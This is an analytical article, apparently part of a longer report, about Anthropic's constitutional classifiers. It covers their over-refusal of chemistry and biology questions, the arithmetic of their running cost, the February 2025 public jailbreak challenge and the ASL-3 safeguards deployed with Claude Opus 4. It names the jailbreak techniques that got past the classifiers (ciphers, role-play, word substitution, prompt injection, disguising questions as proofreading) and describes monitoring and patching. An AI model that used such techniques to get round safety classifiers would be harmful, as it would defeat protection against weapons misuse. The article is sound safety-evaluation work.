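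| GPQA chemistry question | 26.05% | 5% |

The last row is an extreme case. Few chemists ask exam questions all day, and they use chatbots largely for help with emails or computer code. A chemist's requests are also alike, so blocks would tend to cluster. Some chemists might have no trouble for weeks, while others would find the system useless for their main subject.

This is hard to see in the average because specialists are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 comes from a research chemist and the classifiers block 26% of those conversations. A sample of 5,000 would include about five of them, with one or two blocked. They would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Halving or doubling the rate at which research chemists are wrongly blocked would therefore barely change the average.

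The three limits used to choose thresholds also didn't apply specifically to chemistry. The WildChat limits covered general conversation, and the OR-Bench limit covered suspicious-sounding requests across ten broad categories. A pair of thresholds could satisfy all three limits while blocking a large share of research chemistry. A fourth limit, for instance on GPQA chemistry, would have protected specialists directly, but to meet it the developers would have had to raise the thresholds and let more attacks through, or train a better classifier.

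Adding harmless categories can help when the classifier mistakes ordinary research for weapons work, but it can't resolve cases where legitimate research requires the same knowledge as a weapon. After its 2026 update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company proposed giving trusted researchers separate access, which means checking who is asking as well as what they ask.

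## What the classifiers cost to run

Besides refusing some harmless requests, the classifiers use computing power on every exchange. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the two classifiers in the chemical-weapons version, both built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an increase called the inference overhead.

### Reproducing the 23.7%

The researchers counted the tokens that each model would handle in an average exchange and multiplied them by the prices Anthropic charges developers to use its models. They did not measure chip time or electricity. Anthropic charges more for output tokens, which a model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads.

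The token counts come from 1,000 prompts and their answers, drawn at random from Claude.ai. The average answer had 607 tokens. The average prompt had 19,323, or about 15,000 words, which is far more than people usually type into a chat window. Long pasted documents probably raise the average, as do long conversations, because Claude receives all the earlier turns again with each new message.

Sharma and colleagues cite Anthropic's price list but don't give the rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The relevant rates for the classifiers are those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic lowered to $0.80 and $4 on 3 December 2024 (*Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock*).

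| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost of 1,000 average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the guarded model | 19,323 | 607 | $67.08 |
| Input classifier | 19,323 | 1 | $15.46 |
| Output classifier | 607 | 0 | $0.49 |

The input classifier writes only its one-word verdict, and the output classifier writes nothing. With $N$ for the length of the prompt and $M$ for the length of the answer, the overhead is

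$$\frac{0.80\,(N+M)+4}{3N+15M}=\frac{0.80\times 19{,}930+4}{3\times 19{,}323+15\times 607}\approx 0.238$$

This gives 23.8%, and the difference from the published 23.7% probably comes from rounding. Willison's *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%* lists the previous Haiku rates as $1 and $5. At those rates the overhead would be 29.7%, so the researchers almost certainly used the lower ones.

The input classifier, which processes the prompt, accounts for about 97% of the compute that the classifiers add. The output classifier accounts for only 0.7 of the 23.8 percentage points of added compute, although it gives a score at every token. Partly for this reason, Cunningham and colleagues studied ways to classify prompts, rather than answers, with less compute.

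The overhead therefore varies widely between exchanges. For a question of 100 tokens with an answer of 600, the same formula gives about 6%, because most of the cost comes from the text Claude writes, while the classifiers only read. For a very long document with a one-line answer, the overhead approaches 0.80 divided by 3, or 26.7%. The relative overhead for most chats may be lower than the published average suggests, but long prompts account for most of the total cost.

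### The prototype would have cost almost as much as Claude

The prototype's two classifiers were each as large as the model they guarded. Sharma and colleagues did not publish the prototype's overhead, saying only that the later system's was lower, but it can be calculated from their token counts and Sonnet's list prices. By this calculation, the input classifier costs $57.98 per 1,000 average exchanges and the output classifier costs $1.82, together adding about 89% to the guarded model's $67.08.

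The two classifiers are extra copies of the model, but running them less than triples the cost because neither generates an answer. The input classifier processes the same input as Claude, and the output classifier processes 607 tokens at a fifth of the price of Claude's output tokens.

On a service with a million average exchanges a day, classifiers of the prototype's size would cost about $59,800 a day at list prices. The smaller, Haiku-based classifiers would cost about $15,900, nearly three-quarters less.

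### What the calculation assumes

The input classifier's prompt, or wrapper, is the same for every conversation. The researchers assumed that the system processes it once and stores the result, so they left it out of the overhead. For the fine-tuned classifiers, processing the published wrapper each time would add only about one percentage point to the overhead, because it is only a little over 500 words long.

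The overhead estimates are also calculated as if the output classifier read each finished answer in one go. In a live system, it has to process the answer token by token as Claude writes it, which uses chips less efficiently. This is one reason output tokens cost more than input tokens. If the output classifier's tokens were priced as output tokens, the overhead would rise from 23.8% to 26.7%. For classifiers of the prototype's size, it would rise from 89% to 100%.

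The largest uncertainty comes from using list prices in place of what Anthropic itself pays to run a model. List prices include a profit margin, which may differ between models. When Anthropic cut Haiku's price, the overhead calculated from list prices fell from 29.7% to 23.8%, although a Haiku-sized classifier still required the same amount of computation. On the same day, Anthropic began offering a faster version of Haiku at the old price, so list prices also depend on speed.

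Cunningham and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original paper, put the overhead of using Haiku to guard Sonnet at approximately 25%. They give this figure as background, without a separate calculation, so it is hardly an independent check. For commercial reasons, they also withheld the model design details that would reveal the true running costs. The 23.7% figure is best read as roughly a quarter.

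The calculation covers only the cost of running the classifiers. Writing the synthetic data and training on it also cost money, but Anthropic pays for those once per version rather than per exchange.

### Prompting a larger model instead

Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three prompted ones. Prompting an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier avoids training, but the prompted classifiers had a higher overhead and did worse on attacks and refusals.

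The overheads in the table are again arithmetic from the researchers' token counts and the list prices.

| Classifiers | Base model | Overhead | Robustness and added refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | Most attacks stopped, fewest refusals added |
| Prompted, no examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | Worse on both |
| Prompted, chain of thought | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | Worse on both |
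| Prompted, 32 examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89%, if stored examples are free | Worse on both |

With chain of thought, a classifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. This adds about 11 points to the cost because the two classifiers write an average of 233 and 250 tokens of reasoning, charged at the higher rate. Together, that is almost as much text as Claude's answer. The user would also notice a delay if the system waited for the input classifier to finish reasoning before showing anything.

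The figure for 32 examples depends heavily on the assumption about stored wrappers. If the examples average 500 tokens, they add up to 16,000 tokens for each classifier, and processing them again for every exchange would bring the overhead to about 230%. Even when a system stores the results of processing a long prompt, it has to keep them in memory and read them for each new token, so the actual overhead is above 89%.

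In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues selected training examples under 1,000 tokens that the classifier had got wrong when prompted without examples. They then added growing numbers of these to the prompt, half harmful and half harmless. With more examples, the classifier generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate, but it still performed worse than the smaller fine-tuned classifier, and each example made the prompt longer. Fine-tuning lets a developer use far more examples because the classifier learns from them during training and does not have to process them again for each user.

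The saving comes from the smaller model, which fine-tuning made good enough to use. All the prompted classifiers ran on Sonnet, and a prompted Haiku would have cost the same 24% as the fine-tuned one, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning is cheaper in itself. Including a prompted Haiku would also have shown how much of the improvement in robustness came from the training.

### What a larger classifier gains

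Haiku's price is low, but a larger model might have caught more attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same amount of data and the same training settings for each. At a fixed false-positive rate, the larger the model, the larger the share of attacks its classifier caught.

Cunningham and colleagues, who used the same five models, give their approximate running costs as a share of the largest.

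| Size | Cost relative to the largest |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.6% |
| Small | 2% |
| Medium | 9% |
| Large | 25% |
| Extra large | 100% |

Each step up therefore multiplies the cost by roughly three to four and a half. The comparison may somewhat understate how well small models can perform. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a developer can train a small model for longer on general text before turning it into a classifier, which improves it without making it more expensive to run.

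At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the harmless chemistry questions from GPQA and MMLU. Sharma and colleagues therefore expect the high block rate on graduate-level chemistry to fall as models improve.

That expectation is plausible, but the comparison used a fixed robustness of only 20%, which presumably means that each classifier caught a fifth of the attacks. Stopping 95% of them requires much lower thresholds, where hard chemistry and weapons chemistry are more difficult to tell apart. The benefit of size could be larger or smaller at those thresholds.

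#### Trading size, robustness and refusals

A larger classifier separates attacks from harmless requests better, so developers can use it to catch more attacks or to block fewer harmless requests. In an invented example, a small classifier catches 80% of attacks and blocks 0.5% of harmless conversations. A larger one that costs four times as much might catch 90% of attacks while still blocking 0.5% of harmless conversations. With a higher threshold, it might catch 80% and block only 0.1%. Keeping the smaller classifier would save money, but the developers would have to let through more attacks or refuse more harmless requests.

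Training a classifier on more data does not increase the compute it needs for each exchange. Sharma and colleagues trained Haiku classifiers on subsets of their data and found that those trained on larger subsets caught substantially more attacks at the same false-positive rate. In another experiment, they used a quarter of the training tokens and varied the number of augmentation techniques. Using more techniques also generally helped.

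The system's history suggests that these improvements can outweigh a reduction in classifier size. The rebuilt prototype used classifiers made from Haiku and refused far less traffic than the Sonnet-based original. It was at least as robust on the old bounty prompts and cost a little over a quarter as much to run.

The same improved method would probably have worked even better with a Sonnet-sized classifier, but with an overhead of about 89%. The experiments with five sizes suggest that Anthropic gave up some accuracy to reduce the overhead, which probably hurt chemists with difficult questions, among others.

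### Guarding a more expensive model

The overhead is a percentage of the guarded model's cost, so it falls when the same classifiers guard a more expensive model. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, five times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 1,000 exchanges of the same average length, Opus 4 would cost $335.38 instead of Sonnet's $67.08, while the Haiku-based classifiers would still cost $15.95, an overhead of about 4.8%.

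The lower percentage would not save Anthropic any money, since the classifiers would still cost 1.6 cents per exchange, but Anthropic could absorb that cost more easily in the price of the model. A developer who used Haiku-based classifiers to guard Haiku itself would again face an overhead of about 89%. The strongest safeguards apply to the most capable models, which tend to be the most expensive, and this makes the cost of the classifiers easier to absorb.

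When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, one outside commenter similarly estimated the increase at probably around 4% and plausibly 10%. The lower figure applies if running costs are proportional to list prices, and the higher if Opus 4 costs only about twice as much to run as Sonnet, despite being priced five times as high. The commenter used an overhead of 20% on Sonnet. The published figure of 23.7% would give 4.7% and 11.9%.

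Both estimates assume classifiers the same size as those in the January 2025 paper. The overhead would increase with classifier size, and token-by-token checking would also raise it.

Anthropic gives no percentage for the overhead in its report on activating ASL-3. It states that in pre-launch testing the classifiers substantially reduced successful jailbreaks while adding "only moderate compute overhead", a phrase it repeats in the announcement. "Moderate" could describe the outside estimate or a much higher figure, because Sharma and colleagues had used the word for 23.7%.

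## The public challenge of February 2025

When Anthropic announced the constitutional classifiers paper on 3 February 2025, it had not published any test in which people attacked the improved classifiers directly. It opened a public demo the same day and closed it on 10 February. Anyone could try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. The goal was to pass all eight levels with a single prompting strategy.

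Sharma and colleagues had Claude grade each answer by comparing it with one from an unguarded model, and participants automatically received the result. A participant who failed could change the prompt and submit again. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the challenge, so everyone attacked the same system.

At first Anthropic offered no prize money. On 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first participant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later added prizes for two others who had passed every level, which brought the total to $55,000.

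### Four winners, one universal jailbreak

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced the first success on 9 February, and The Decoder (2025) quoted him as adding that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. A team of two had found one by the end of the demo.

Sharma and colleagues counted only that team's jailbreak as universal. They called a second one borderline because the participant had to give Claude parts of the answer to pass the last question and change the approach considerably for some other questions. The other two winners did not meet the contest's criteria for universality. They had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

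Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report lists all four winners under a heading about how hard universal jailbreaks are to find, so a reader could easily think that participants found four of them. In 2026, Anthropic said that they had found one universal jailbreak.

The count might be higher under the paper's looser definition, which requires a strategy to work on the vast majority of questions rather than all of them. The borderline jailbreak might meet this definition, although an attacker without training would not know which parts of an answer to feed the model. Two more participants passed seven levels but not the eighth. If either used one strategy throughout, that strategy might also qualify.

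### How much work it took

Sharma and colleagues report 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. These figures cover only people who passed the first level, which was meant to select people with some jailbreaking experience. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo and spent over 10,000 hours on it. The four winners were 1.2% of those who passed the first level and 0.03% of everyone who tried the demo.

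Neither percentage is a good estimate of a determined attacker's chances, because most people stopped early. Anthropic estimates that each winner worked for at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The 339 participants averaged about 11. The four winners used about 200 of the 3,700 hours, leaving 3,500, enough for at most 106 other people to have worked 33 hours each. So at least 4 in 110 (3.6%) of those who worked that long succeeded. The real share was probably much higher, since many of the remaining hours must have come from people who gave up sooner.

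The average of 50 hours also leaves out anyone who needed more time than the demo allowed, since they counted as failures. A longer challenge might have produced more winners and a higher average.

Strategies did not transfer easily from one question to the next. Even after getting seven answers, participants needed at least three hours of active work to get the eighth. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. As in the bounty, a real attacker would not have this feedback. Sharma and colleagues point out that on a live service, Anthropic could also investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. Both differences made the demo easier for attackers than a live service would be, though the one-week limit made it harder.

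The most successful strategies included ciphers and other encodings, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection. Ciphers and word substitution exploit the output classifier's weakness with coded text, and the input classifier evidently missed some of these attempts.

### Did jailbroken answers contain less detail?

Anthropic argues that even successful jailbreaks usually made Claude's answers worse. Its evidence is a table of rubric scores, which measure how detailed an answer is. The second column averages the scores of only the jailbroken answers that passed. The last column, added here, divides that average by the unguarded model's average.

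| Question | Jailbroken answers | Pass mark | Unguarded answers | Jailbroken as a share of unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

Unguarded answers scored much higher than jailbroken ones on seven of the eight questions. On the second question, jailbroken answers scored 4.8 and unguarded ones 4.4, although Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher".

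The jailbroken average leaves out every answer that scored below 4, while the unguarded average includes weak answers, so the exception doesn't mean that a jailbreak improved Claude's chemistry. Suppose five unguarded answers scored 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, for an average of 4.4. Dropping the 3 would raise the average to 4.75, almost the same as the jailbroken score. The pass mark for this question was also unusually close to the unguarded average, so any answer that passed had to be nearly as detailed as a typical unguarded one.

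The other seven gaps have a similar problem in reverse. Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, and that this probably explains much of the difference. The scores fit that explanation well, since the jailbroken average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six of the eight questions. On the last question it equals the pass mark, so practically every passing answer must have scored exactly 5. These averages mostly reflect where Anthropic set the pass mark. If it had required 7 points on the last question, the winners might have reached 7 or failed.

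Question 6 is more informative, because participants beat the pass mark by two points without any reason to. Their score of 6.0 was still well below the unguarded average of 9.6. This is some evidence that jailbreaks degrade answers, but it comes from one question and from people who were not trying to get the most detailed answer. Anthropic would have had to pay for detail beyond the pass mark to test the claim properly.

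### Why the two contests are not comparable

Four participants got the model to answer all eight questions in the public challenge. Nobody had got it to answer all ten in the invited bug bounty of 2024, a few months earlier. Almost everything besides the classifiers had also changed between the two, so the results alone don't show that the classifiers had become weaker.

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
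|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Later chemical-weapons classifiers |
| Subject | All CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten | Eight different ones |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading, with repeated submissions |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 13,960, of whom 339 passed the first level |
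| Time allowed | Two months | One week |
| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report, with payment for partial success | Prizes only for passing all eight levels |
| Passed every question | None | Four, one with a universal jailbreak |

Sharma and colleagues give no refusal rate for the demo. If its classifiers resembled the chemical-weapons version in their paper, they blocked far fewer harmless requests than the prototype did, which would have made it easier for attackers to disguise a harmful question as an ordinary one.

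Feedback may have mattered just as much. Suppose a participant cannot tell a passing answer from a near miss, and each answer they submit has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 10% with two submissions and 87% with 40. A participant who learns from each failure would do better.

The public challenge and the bounty also differed in the number of questions and probably in their difficulty. The challenge may not have had a question as hard as the one that eliminated almost everyone in the bounty. Its questions also came from a single field, so a disguise that worked on one question was more likely to work on the next.

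The bounty's participants had some advantages over the public, since Anthropic had chosen them partly for their experience and they had two months. But the public challenge drew many more people, which raised the chance that at least one would get past the classifiers.

The bounty's total of zero and the challenge's total of four also count different things. The bounty was for one jailbreak that worked on every question, but two of the four challenge winners used separate jailbreaks for different questions. The closest comparison is between no universal jailbreak and one, and a difference of one would be weak evidence of a change in robustness even under identical conditions. To measure such a change, Anthropic would have needed similar attackers to try the same questions on both systems, with the same feedback.

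### Objections from outside

The lack of pay drew complaints as soon as the demo opened. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted an X user who accused the company of having the community do its work "with no reward" so that it could profit from a closed model. Anthropic's launch post had presented the demo as a safety measure to stress-test the system before using it in production. The company introduced prizes two days later, without saying in its post whether the complaints were the reason. The prizes only partly met the objection, because all the money went to the four winners and the other participants who passed the first level contributed about 3,500 hours unpaid.

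The demo also had technical faults. On launch day, VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported an interface bug that let people advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. Those who did so included Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing attacks on new models. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a later podcast interview with him, lists interface bugs, failures of the automatic judge and changing criteria for success among the disputes over the challenge. Pliny also wanted open data, and he declined to compete for the $30,000 in prizes.

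Anthropic's update partly confirms the complaint about the grader. Sharma and colleagues found that it had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most participants ran it again. Regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. The researchers corrected the errors and regraded the work of the two people who had stopped at the last question, and the number of winners stayed at four. The grader's errors therefore probably had little effect on the final result, although a wrongly rejected answer could have led someone to abandon a good strategy.

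The update does not mention the interface bug. If Anthropic counted people who had skipped ahead, the figure of 339 is too high. The bug probably did not affect the number of winners, because Anthropic examined their jailbreaks to decide which were universal. Outsiders cannot check those decisions without seeing the attacks. Anthropic had good reason not to publish working jailbreaks for chemical-weapons questions, but it could have let independent reviewers examine them in confidence.

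Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the challenge on the day it opened, tried its first question on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 answered the question, which was about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent, and added a disclaimer at the end. This raises doubts about how realistically the question tested for dangerous help, because advice on protective equipment is less dangerous than instructions for making a weapon, and an attacker could evidently get it elsewhere. Passing the first level showed that a participant could get past the classifiers, but not that the answer was of much use. Anthropic later conceded that the questions a real attacker needs answered might be easier to get past the classifiers than the ones it had chosen.

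Willison also thought Anthropic had set the wrong goal. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection. Anthropic had chosen the goal because it worried far more about sustained access than about single leaks. The classifiers did much worse by Willison's standard than the single universal jailbreak suggests, because hundreds of people got past them at least once, and six did so on at least seven of the eight questions.

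## The version deployed with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, about fourteen weeks after the public challenge ended, with constitutional classifiers checking its traffic. It was the first model the company placed under ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks for CBRN weapons, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution and kept the option of removing them later.

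Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks on 8 August 2024, about nine and a half months before the launch of Claude Opus 4. The two-month test of the prototype and the public challenge of February 2025 took place in between. Before the launch, Anthropic ran another paid bounty through HackerOne, in which attackers tried to get past the new ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

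### What Anthropic shipped

Anthropic's launch announcement describes classifiers that block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". According to a footnote in the longer report on activating ASL-3, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, at least initially. At launch, Opus 4 therefore had only its own refusals and the other baseline safeguards against questions about chemical weapons, even though the public challenge had been entirely about chemical weapons.

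Anthropic was considering extending the classifiers to some other CBRN threats. It did not explain why it started with biology, the field in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some worrying progress. It keeps the details of its threat models secret to avoid encouraging misuse.

The constitution for the chemical-weapons version divided content into harmful and harmless. For the production version, Anthropic used three classes: prohibited uses, uses that could be legitimate but are relevant to the threats it worries about, and clearly permissible uses. For example, a question about how a vaccine maker grows a virus might belong to the second class, and a question about how vaccines train the immune system might belong to the third. A language model wrote example prompts and answers for all three classes.

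Anthropic does not say whether the classifiers block the middle class for ordinary users. Keeping this class separate could help a developer check examples close to the boundary more carefully, since they are the hardest to label correctly. It might also let Anthropic lift some blocks for a vetted laboratory while still blocking prohibited uses.

The production classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge, and Anthropic held them to a lower false-positive rate. Anthropic warned that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the earlier results implied. Both changes tend to let more attacks through, since smaller classifiers are less accurate and a lower false-positive target usually requires a higher threshold. Better training data and the narrower subject could have offset this, so Anthropic had to test the new classifiers directly.

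### Tests before release

Anthropic ran five automated tests on a release candidate, the near-final version of the system. It counted a case as blocked if the classifiers flagged either the prompt or a model's answer to it.

| Test | What it contained | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised biology questions | 25 questions under many known disguises, about 10,000 prompts in all | 99.7% |
| Saved bounty attacks | Attacks from the earlier bounty that had drawn a detailed answer | 98.3% |
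| WMDP | A public benchmark of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT | A benchmark of virology questions | 72.3% |
| Internal trial | Prompts from an exercise in planning an attack | 100% |

#### The disguised questions

A biology expert wrote the 25 questions to resemble those Anthropic expects from someone trying to build a weapon. Anthropic then applied known jailbreak techniques to the questions and dropped any technique that made them too complicated for even a helpful-only model to answer. The classifiers missed about 30 of the roughly 10,000 remaining prompts.

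The 99.7% score is higher than the chemical-weapons version's 95.6%, but the earlier test used disguises that the classifiers had not been trained on. Anthropic calls the new disguises "known", so the classifiers had probably been trained on many of them. The score also does not rule out a universal jailbreak, because a single disguise that worked on all 25 questions would account for only 25 of the 30 misses.

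The test also differed from the product because its answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not Opus 4. A more capable model may be able to understand an elaborately disguised request and still give a useful answer where an older one gets confused.

#### The saved bounty attacks

The second test is more informative because people had devised the attacks. Anthropic used attacks from the earlier bounty that had drawn an answer at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's. The system that had withstood the bounty blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, which reduced the miss rate from 6.9% to 1.7%.

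The smaller, more lenient classifiers did better in this comparison, although Anthropic had warned that they might do worse. But the comparison favours the newer system, because the bounty's participants had tailored their attacks to the old one. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it had trained the newer system on variants of these attacks, as it did in a separate experiment on repairs. If it had, 98.3% would overstate how well the newer system handles attacks it has not seen.

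The bounty's ten questions covered the whole CBRN domain, but the production classifiers covered only biology at first. A biology classifier should miss attacks about chemical or nuclear weapons and would then score far below 98.3%. So either Anthropic limited this test to biology, or the release candidate covered more than the classifiers that went live.

#### Why 100% was not the aim

Anthropic used the other three tests to check whether the classifiers recognise a broad range of dangerous biology when it is not disguised. It did not expect them to block everything in WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or in VCT, the Virology Capabilities Test. Because publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be hazardous, the WMDP team wrote questions about neighbouring knowledge, and the VCT team left out some clearly hazardous information. A classifier that blocked every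 question in either set would block a lot of science that Anthropic wants Claude to discuss.

The internal trial did contain the kind of request the classifiers are for, and there they blocked everything.

It is hard to tell from the two public benchmarks whether the classifiers did well. Some of the 35.4% of WMDP questions that passed may have deserved a block, and some of the 64.6% that did not pass may have been harmless. Anthropic would have had to label the questions against its own constitution to separate the two kinds of error. The 72.3% figure on VCT is also discouraging for a working virologist, because it suggests that the classifiers would often interrupt expert discussion of viruses even after the most obviously dangerous topics had been removed.

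### A trial with a working jailbreak

Attackers found ways past earlier and related versions of the release candidate, so Anthropic also tested how much a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans with a rubric prepared beforehand.

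The participants formed three groups of eight. One group had only internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert-developed jailbreak whenever the model refused. The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than the other two, and the third group did no better than the group with internet search. This suggests that the jailbreak reduced Claude's abilities, since otherwise the third group should have done about as well as the second.

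This trial is stronger evidence that jailbreaks degrade answers than the rubric scores from the public challenge, because it measured what people could do with the answers. But with eight people in a group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with the jailbreak also had technical trouble at the start and received an extra day to make up for it. Anthropic confirmed that the tool worked, but lost time and frustration may still have lowered the group's scores. The company cautions that the result applies to one jailbreak and may not hold for all.

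### Repairing a breach

Since Anthropic expected people to keep finding jailbreaks, its case for the safeguards depends on patching them quickly. A developer may have only one example of a new attack, and training a classifier on that example does little to help it recognize the same trick used with a different question. The remedy, called jailbreak proliferation, is to have a language model write many more attacks of the same kind.

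When someone reports an attack, such as one that hides a forbidden question in a request to proofread a play, a language model summarises the trick and uses it to disguise hundreds of other forbidden questions. The developers fine-tune the classifier on these variants together with harmless prompts, then reset its threshold.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach on six families of attack. They gave each defence one successful example from each family and generated up to 1,000 variants per family. They compared five ways of using the variants, including writing search patterns that filter out similar text and adding the closest examples to the classifier's prompt. Fine-tuning the input classifier worked best. It cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three guarded models.

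The researchers also tried altered forms of each attack that the classifier had not seen, such as the same trick in another encoding, and their success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. The researchers set the threshold to keep refusals of ordinary requests at the old level, so little of the improvement came from blocking more requests.

When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on the original examples, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks succeeded across the two kinds of test. Training with the full set of variants lowered the rate to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less.

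#### Anthropic's own test

Anthropic repeated the experiment on about 16,000 prompts from its bounty. It split them by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting the attacks by date is better than splitting them at random, because a real repair also has to work on later attacks. But many of the same people probably appear in both halves, using the same favourite techniques. The later attacks were also aimed at the old classifiers, so the test does not include attackers who discover that their technique has stopped working and change it. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the repairs work may design attacks to exploit them.

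After the repair, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of the biology questions in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had begun to block more biology in general, and that generating more harmless examples of advanced biology could probably reverse this. That would be consistent with the earlier experiments on harmless data, but Anthropic reports no test of it. Repairs recur as new jailbreaks are found, and if each one added another 3.6 percentage points, a handful would double the rate at which the system wrongly blocks researchers' questions.

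Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it took one to two hours, and deploying it could take days. Anthropic's overall estimate of one to ten days for common repairs therefore mostly reflects work other than training, and it excludes the time before anyone notices the attack.

### Noticing attacks and making exceptions

Peng and colleagues name two conditions for relying on quick repairs. The developer has to learn of an attack before it does harm, and a single bad answer must not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's threat model, in which a non-expert needs help over weeks or months, assumes that one bad answer is not enough. To learn of attacks in time, the company relies on several sources of information.

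Anthropic monitors past conversations offline. It planned to run these monitors on the bounty's traffic too, where it knows that people are trying to break the system, to see how many of them the monitors catch. It also pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

The bounty became permanent at launch, with Opus 4 as the new target. It pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answers and how well. Anthropic calculates that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours to earn the maximum would make $520 an hour. Participants in the first bounty averaged about $20 an hour, though that figure includes everyone who failed.

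Some customers need the knowledge that the classifiers block. Anthropic offers exemptions from certain classifier actions to organisations it already has a relationship with, after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage policy. It continues to monitor them and can switch the classifiers back on. Exemptions reduce the harm that false positives do to large laboratories and companies, and give legitimate users less reason to look for jailbreaks. Independent researchers and students are less likely to qualify.

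### One day in five to ten

Anthropic estimated that, with these protections, a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. It added that the jailbreaks available on those days would probably degrade Claude's answers at least somewhat.

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at the estimate. If each public jailbreak stays open for three days before Anthropic repairs it, a new one can appear every 15 to 30 days without exceeding the estimate. If detection and repair take ten days, a new one can appear only every 50 to 100 days. The estimate therefore depends as much on how often people publish jailbreaks, which Anthropic does not control, as on how fast the company finds and repairs them.

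An attacker can ask dozens of questions in one long session. If they could save the answers and use them after the vulnerability is fixed, a system that is vulnerable one day in ten would protect against much less than nine-tenths of the risk.

Anthropic considers other routes less likely: discovering a universal jailbreak alone, buying one, misusing a vetted customer's exemption or stealing the model's weights. It argues that a lone attacker would have to find a jailbreak well before the many other people looking for one, because Anthropic would start repairs as soon as anyone reported it. This assumes that different people tend to find the same jailbreaks. An attacker whose method nobody else had thought of could keep using it for longer.

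Anthropic listed responses it could make if jailbreaks proved more common than expected, such as larger classifiers and higher bounties. It promised that its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate any change serious enough to undermine its argument and take corrective action within 30 days.

### What attackers later achieved

In May 2025 Anthropic reported only that the new bounty and other testing had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that it had found fixes for them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published more exact figures in January 2026, in Anthropic's follow-up to the original classifiers paper. They compared newer systems with a "last-generation" baseline, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an input classifier made from Claude 3.5 Haiku and an output classifier made from a smaller internal model.

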